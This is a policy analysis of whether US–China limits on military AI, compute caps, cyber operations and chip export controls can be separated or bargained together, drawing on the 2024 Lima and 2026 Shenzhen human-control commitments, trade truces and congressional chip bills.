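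Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for advanced AI already creates these dangers and that clearer threats would make them easier to manage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lends this some support, warning that a lead of several months could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure even though nobody knows what either state would treat as intolerable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical of the whole debate and cites the sabotage argument as an example of hype about how far AI will transform deterrence.

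Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy them, but this would make a compute cap harder to verify because inspectors would have more trouble finding and counting the chips. If the governments wanted an easily verified cap, they would have to give up concealment, though they could still protect the data centres in ways that leave them visible.

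A narrow cyber ban would cause fewer conflicts, because the governments could agree not to attack hospitals and nuclear command systems and still threaten to hack a data centre. The same power plant may supply a data centre and a city, so a ban on attacking power grids would be more difficult. If inspectors could reliably detect forbidden training runs, the governments would have less need to threaten sabotage and could more safely promise not to attack data centres. That promise therefore depends on a working compute agreement, at least for anyone who accepts the argument for deterrence by sabotage.

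### Autonomous weapons and cyber operations

A human-control rule depends on the officer seeing accurate information and the weapon carrying out the officer's commands. Hackers could undermine both without either army breaking the rule. If they changed the label on a map, an officer might approve an attack on a hospital, believing it was a command post. The decision log would correctly show that a person had approved the target.

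Hacking would also make violations harder to prove. A government whose drones attacked without approval could claim that hackers had disabled the approval control. Because the claim might be true, investigators would have to find out whether hackers were responsible before they could judge whether the government had complied with the weapons limit. Secure records would help, but neither side could expect full access to the other's military networks.

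Fast cyberattacks could also push commanders to automate. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones that need approval by radio before each attack, and enemy hackers cut the link to 400 of them. If the army obeys the approval rule, it loses 400 possible attacks while already under pressure, so its commander will want to let those drones attack without approval. This is plausible, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

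The same pressure exists in cyber defence. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes proposals from a dialogue between experts at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The experts worry that a defensive AI system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate within minutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar rules and wants both countries to adopt the same definition of "meaningful human control".

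Their proposals would require human control over cyber operations without banning them. Neither army would have to give up any hacking tools, which makes the rule easier to accept. But the victim of an attack would still have no direct way to tell whether a person had ordered it. Neither government has adopted the proposals. Jiang (2026) adds that satellite internet has blurred the boundary between space security and cybersecurity, because hackers might reach a nuclear command system through a satellite or its ground station. He describes trust between the two countries on cybersecurity as very low.

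Cyber operations could replace only some of what an army gave up under a limit on autonomous weapons. Armies could move money and engineers into hacking, as navies turned to building cruisers after the 1922 limits on battleships. Hackers might blind the air defences that protect a column of tanks, but they can't destroy the tanks or hold ground. Conversely, a ban on hacking power grids would not stop a government from bombing one with drones. But the government would find it much harder to deny responsibility for the bombing, so drones are a poor substitute for a secret cyberattack in peacetime.

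Cyber disputes have not prevented the two governments from making general commitments on military AI. Reports of the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telephone networks appeared in autumn 2024, shortly before Biden and Xi met in Lima. The latest report on Volt Typhoon came out in October 2026, a month before the Shenzhen meeting. In both cases Washington still announced a point of agreement on human control. A cyberattack that caused a blackout or deaths would be a much harder test, and so would a weapons limit that required either military to give something up.

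### Commitments that can stand alone

A government can keep some promises whatever its rival does, because keeping them benefits it anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons this way. Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each already wanted humans to decide on nuclear use for his own reasons. Neither side had anything to gain by cheating, so the agreement could hold without the threat of punishment.

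The idea of keeping nuclear launches under human control came from experts before the presidents adopted it. According to Brookings (2025), participants in its dialogue with Tsinghua found that they agreed on this, and they also wrote a shared glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. CNAS argues that reaffirming the commitment would suit Trump's aims, because he has called for arms control talks with China and Russia. It suggests that experts discuss the details of AI in nuclear operations.

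This incentive could weaken if a government feared losing its ability to retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, although according to most accounts a small crew kept the final decision. A state that found hackers in its nuclear command network might want to automate more of its launch process. The nuclear commitment can therefore hold without the other limits in ordinary times, but a ban on intrusions into nuclear command would make it more secure.

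Accident warnings can also work without limits in other areas if the other side is likely to notice the accident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, the United States would want China to know that nobody had ordered an attack, even if China had failed to report its own accidents. That incentive is weaker if China would probably never find the agent, so a promise to report every serious accident would depend more on reciprocity.

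Some safety research may be worth sharing even if the other side shares nothing. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could benefit from publishing methods for keeping AI under human control, because Chinese developers might use them and become less likely to lose control of a model. It limits this advice to alignment and control research, and wants Washington to stay vigilant about other American technology. Some methods for testing whether a model can hack would be riskier to publish, since they could help an attacker choose the best model for hacking.

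Chinese and American participants in the talks make a similar case for cooperation without trust. Writing from Tsinghua, Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest, especially the shared fear of unintended escalation, kept the experts' dialogue going when relations were tense.

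These commitments last because they require governments to give up little. They can reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but they do little to slow an arms race because each side would act the same way without them. In the table, "inference" marks judgements that are based on reasoning about technology or incentives and have not been tested directly.

| Limit or commitment | What it depends on | Strength of dependence | Evidence |
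|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | Limits on compute | Weak | Inference; the Shenzhen understanding came despite the chip rule |
| Compute cap | Limits on autonomous weapons | Very weak | Inference from the compute that small models need |
| Compute cap | No theft or copying of models | Strong, though company security can do part of the work | US accusations of copying; inference about the effect on a cap |
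| Compute cap | No tampering with monitoring systems | Strong, though secure equipment can do part of the work | Inference; satellite precedent from 1972 |
| Compute cap | Freedom to spy on undeclared projects | Moderate | Past arms control relied on intelligence; inference for AI |
| Restraint in AI development | Freedom to threaten cyber sabotage | Disputed | Strategic argument, a few exercises and loose nuclear precedents |
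| Cyber limit on listed civilian targets | Limits on compute | Weak | Inference |
| Promise not to hack AI data centres | A working compute agreement | Strong if sabotage deters; otherwise weak | Inference from a disputed argument |
| Human control of weapons | Limits on cyber operations | Moderate in peacetime, strong in war | Expert warnings; inference |
| Cyber limit on listed civilian targets | Limits on autonomous weapons | Weak | Inference |
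| Human control of nuclear use | No intrusion into nuclear command | Weak in ordinary times, stronger in a crisis | Matching statements from Lima; inference about a crisis |
| Warnings of accidents the other side would notice | No limit in another area | None | Inference |

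## Do Washington and Beijing want the issues linked?

Neither government has publicly made a limit on military AI conditional on chips or hacking. American officials deliberately keep the subjects separate. Chinese officials object to American chip controls, but they agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel while those controls were in force. In trade, by contrast, China has answered chip controls with controls on minerals, and in 2025 the two governments together suspended some of both sets of controls.

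### Chips and minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Most observers took this as retaliation for Biden's wider controls on chip technology, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The metals are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China makes 99% of the world's raw gallium.

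The next exchange was quicker. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklists to any company at least half owned by firms already on them (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. Washington also cut tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% in return for Chinese help against the drug fentanyl (The Diplomat, *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'*, 2025).

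This linkage needed no inspectors because importers notice when shipments stop. Either government can also restore a suspended rule by publishing a notice. A cheater would therefore gain little before the other side responded, which is rarely true of a hidden training run or a change to a drone's software.

### Licences that China hardly used

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for 25% of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule in January required sellers to show that exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

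Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports, citing a congressional disclosure, that by May 2026 the department had approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. More than 30% were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which McGuire called "astonishing". An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips have at least 1,160 times the computing power that a single foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without an American licence.

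A Commerce official told Congress in July that chip shipments to China had begun but were very few, and government records listed several of the largest orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. In November, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" from China to the country's effort to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported.

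Chinese companies may also have had less reason to buy H200s on American conditions because they could rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad, for instance in Malaysia. The United States does not allow Blackwells into China, but Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* also cites an estimate that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Cutting off the rentals could have shown which explanation matters more, but Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

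Either way, offering more H200s would probably not get much from Beijing in return. Beijing would value Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines more, but Washington is much less willing to allow their sale.

### Three days before Shenzhen

The Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. WilmerHale notes that the department's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore tightening chip controls and negotiating on AI risk in the same month.

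CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China while trying to win the AI race. He answered that the matter had "two very different" components (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). One was the race, in which he said the United States had to stay ahead. The other was the understanding on human control, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

This is de-linking because neither side made agreement on one subject a condition for the other. Washington did not offer to withdraw the chip rule in return for human control, and Beijing did not refuse to discuss human control until the rule was withdrawn. Chips were absent from Trump's opening remarks and from the Chinese readout, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, though the leaders may have discussed them in private. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters, "I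 don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." So the summit affected the timing of chip policy, but there is no sign that he asked for anything on military AI in return for the delay.

Bessent had a good reason to separate the two issues. In NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, he says the United States cannot pause on AI because China won't. A promise to keep a person involved in major operations does not slow American companies, so he could accept it without hurting the United States in its AI competition with China. Separating the issues would be harder if the promise covered weapons the Pentagon wanted.

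Chinese ministries connected the chip rule to the wider relationship. The foreign ministry said the rule went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

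Yet on 24 November, eight days after the rule, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. It kept a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America that the new date roughly matches the tariff truce's expiry on 10 January. Beijing thus kept the minerals ban available for the next round of trade talks instead of using it to punish the chip rule.

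A few Chinese commentators link minerals to military AI directly. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that China's control of rare earths would deny the United States "any chance of achieving AI for evil purposes". Gao does not speak for the government, but China's ban on sales to the American military follows similar reasoning. The ban is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the chip controls, since it tries to hold back the other side's armed forces without seeking an agreement.

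### What American experts want

McGuire wants Washington to tell Beijing that it will hold a dialogue only if the talks are limited to AI safety, and to tighten export controls at the same time. He says that the United States sent leading technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He thinks Beijing treats such meetings as a way to get technology.

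McGuire's longer argument does involve linkage. He puts China about eight months behind the United States and thinks it will refuse any real limit while it hopes to catch up. If tighter controls widened the gap to 18 or 24 months, he argues, Beijing would fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would comply because American models could expose cheating. This is close to what Conconi calls participation linkage.

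Washington's reasons for signing at that point are less clear. According to CBS News, Trump said in September that the US led by a year or more, and gave that as a reason not to open American AI to China or slow down. A president with twice that lead might see even less need for a cap. McGuire also says any agreement made now would be impossible to verify. Better models might help analysts search satellite images and financial records, but they would not give inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

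The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports dialogue, hotlines and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a country that cheats on a limit gains an advantage over one that complies. The paper cites the Soviet germ-weapons programme, a strong example, and Japan's exit from the Washington naval treaty, a weaker one because it also freed the other signatories from the treaty's limits.

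R Street also says that AI has nothing comparable to naval tonnage. This is true of a model's capabilities, which nobody can determine from its size. But inspectors can count chips, and could probably check compliance with a high cap on very large training runs. R Street's warning applies better to low caps, weapons software and hacking.

Scholars at Brookings have concentrated on reducing risks. Sisson wants humans to keep deciding whether to start certain cyberattacks, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to exchange safety methods unconditionally. Such an exchange could continue during a dispute over chips, but Washington could not use it to win a concession.

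CNAS wants Trump to raise military AI with Xi now, despite China's record on the 2015 hacking accord. The expert talks it suggests would be useful even between governments that distrust each other. The Center for American Progress would go further and have the two countries discuss slowing advanced AI development to gain time for safety work. Beijing would very likely ask what happens to chip controls if both sides slow down, so this proposal would be much harder to keep separate from them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly links the two by letting China buy chips in return for a cap on training.

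### What Chinese officials and experts want

Beijing's first demand is that the United States stop what it regards as misuse of export controls. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far, interfering in China's trade with other countries and suppressing its technology industries. Zhu Feng, head of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's decision to compete. China "need not harbor excessive illusions", he said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

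Chinese leaders have long suspected that arms control preserves the lead of whoever is ahead. In July 1963, about 15 months before China's first nuclear test, Beijing denounced the new treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. In 1999 President Jiang Zemin told the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva that disarmament must not become a tool for strong countries to control weak ones. Mao Ning's refusal in October 2026 to join nuclear disarmament talks rested on much the same objection.

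Despite this suspicion, China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in September 1996, two months after what it said was its last test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the ban. China's timing suggests that it can accept a limit once it has most of what it needs, but it is still far from that point in AI chips.

Chinese academics have proposed steps that avoid the problem because they would not cap China's computing power. Jiang, at Fudan, proposes rules for cyberattacks on nuclear command, which would extend the Lima commitment to related decisions. Xiao, at Tsinghua, argues for practical cooperation. These ideas are not government policy, but neither was the Lima commitment when experts first discussed it.

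### Does China keep its commitments?

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. The US State Department's yearly compliance reports give this some support. In them, the department says that Washington cannot tell whether China ended its past biological weapons programme, and it criticises Chinese missile-related exports. In 2026 American officials also alleged that China had resumed nuclear testing.

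The political scientist Evan Medeiros reached a more mixed verdict in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a history of Chinese exports of nuclear and missile technology from 1980 to 2004. He found that China gradually accepted more commitments and kept them better, largely because of American pressure, but that it improved more slowly on missile exports than on nuclear ones. China has also admitted chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times.

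China's border agreements have had mixed results. In 1997 China, Russia and three Central Asian states limited troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometres of their borders and agreed to inspections, and there seems to have been no serious public dispute over compliance since. China and India signed an agreement in 1996 that also restrained border forces, but in 2020 their soldiers fought in the Himalayas and at least 20 Indians were killed. India accused China of breaking their agreements by massing troops, and China blamed India.

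"Poor" therefore seems too sweeping, but the record gives little reason to trust a promise nobody can check. China seems to have complied best where the terms were clear, others could see what it did, and it had its own reasons to comply. Vague terms cause trouble on both sides. The Diplomat noted that several informal US–China deals fell apart in 2025 because the two governments disagreed about what they had agreed to. The Shenzhen understanding faces the same danger.

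### Who would gain from a package?

The United States has far more computing power than China. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American centre, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. To illustrate how this gap affects a limit on chip stocks, suppose the United States has 100 units and China has 10.

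| Limit | United States may have | China may have | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap at 20 | 20 | 20 | The United States gives up 80; China may double |
| Equal cap at 100 | 100 | 100 | The United States stops growing; China may catch up |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 10 | China gives up its chance to catch up |
| Both halve their stocks | 50 | 5 | The United States gives up more chips but keeps its ten-to-one lead |

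The United States would plainly give up more under an equal cap. How much China would lose from a freeze depends on what would have happened without one. If the American stock would have grown to 200 and the Chinese to 40, the gap would have narrowed from ten to one to five to one, and a freeze would prevent that. But if export controls would have held China to 12, the gap would have grown to almost 17 to one, and Beijing would be better off with a freeze. McGuire's strategy depends on persuading Beijing that the second forecast is right. If it is right, Washington would have more to lose from a freeze, because it would be giving up a widening lead.

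A cap on the size of training runs would work differently from a cap on chips. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have both restricted their services in recent months, at least partly because they lacked computing power. A cap just above the largest runs such companies can manage would at first restrict only American developers. If the cap were far above any current run, it would do little to limit either side for a while.

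Washington would therefore want something in return for an equal cap. China could offer limits on the small drones that its factories make cheaply, but the Pentagon wants autonomous drones too. China could also agree to remove its hackers' access to American utilities, but nobody could confirm that the hackers had gone. A long-term promise to supply minerals would be easier to check, though Beijing would be giving up its most effective source of leverage in 2025.

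The two countries could also agree to an unequal ratio, as Japan did in 1922 when it accepted 60% of American capital ship tonnage in return for limits on Pacific bases. A Chinese leader who accepted 10% of American computing power would need a far larger concession and would have to defend the ratio at home.

### What the leaders cannot offer

A scandal at Nvidia has quickly reduced Trump's room to bargain over chips. The New York Times reported in the autumn that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reported. The woman, Alice Huang, had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned, but the board reinstated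 him on 23 November under pressure from Trump.

Testifying under oath on 1 December, he conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He maintained that the company had obeyed the law and that he never believed Alice Huang was a spy, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO angered lawmakers in both US parties. Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat due to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, said it made export-control laws more urgent, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. In *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), Princeton professor Aaron Friedberg says he expects tighter controls.

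On 3 December congressional leaders finished approving the addition of three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending.

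The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which an analyst told CNA would probably be a "pretty big red line" for Beijing. The Chip Security Act would require some chips to report their location. Beijing had already denounced the plan to add the three bills in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

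If the bills pass, Trump will have fewer chip concessions to offer in any package. The Business Times presents this as the bills' purpose, since they would write export controls into law instead of leaving them for a president to bargain with. The location trackers could one day help inspectors check a cap on compute, but Beijing is unlikely to trust a register that only Washington can read.

Some of the strongest American claims that compute and military AI are linked come from supporters of these bills. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that advanced chips drive events on today's battlefields and shape decisions about nuclear weapons. He concluded that the United States should deny China those chips. A negotiator could use the same premise to argue for limiting compute and military AI together.

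Voters might allow more cooperation than Congress will. In a 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, 53% of Americans wanted more cooperation with China, up from 40% a year earlier (Feng 2025, *A temporary calm in the U.S.-China trade war after Trump–Xi meeting*). Most of that change came from Democrats, but the Democrats who won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 are promising stricter chip controls.

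Trump's cabinet is divided too. Bessent complained publicly that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia exports. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that Chinese officials do not know whom to talk to in Washington, and that the scandal has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. If she is right, a chip dispute can set back the AI talks even when neither government has linked the two.

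Trade disputes leave the two governments little room for a larger bargain. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, Voice of America reports. A modest deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction was still unfinished before the Shenzhen summit. The truce that ends on 10 January already links chips, minerals and tariffs, and adding weapons to that negotiation would tie weapons talks to its deadlines.

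Taiwan is an even harder issue. Feng reported that Trump and Xi did not discuss it in Busan, and Wu Xinbo of Fudan University expected them to postpone it until Trump visited China. Beijing stopped nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to the island, so it could ask for an end to those sales as part of a package. But a 1979 American law commits Washington to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan, and Congress would resist any change. Xi could not give up China's claim to the island either. Both militaries also want autonomous weapons and access to each other's networks most for a war over Taiwan.

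Outsiders know less about the limits on Xi. He has made self-reliance in technology a matter of national security, so he cannot easily accept a bargain that leaves China dependent on American chips. Huawei, a powerful company that makes China's leading AI chips, gains a protected home market whenever Washington tightens its export controls, so it has a reason not to want them lifted.

For now, Xi also has a reason to avoid openly linking the issues. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Trump is Xi's "best option" for stopping further chip controls, and that restoring the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. If Congress takes the decision on chip controls away from Trump, Beijing will have less reason to hold back.
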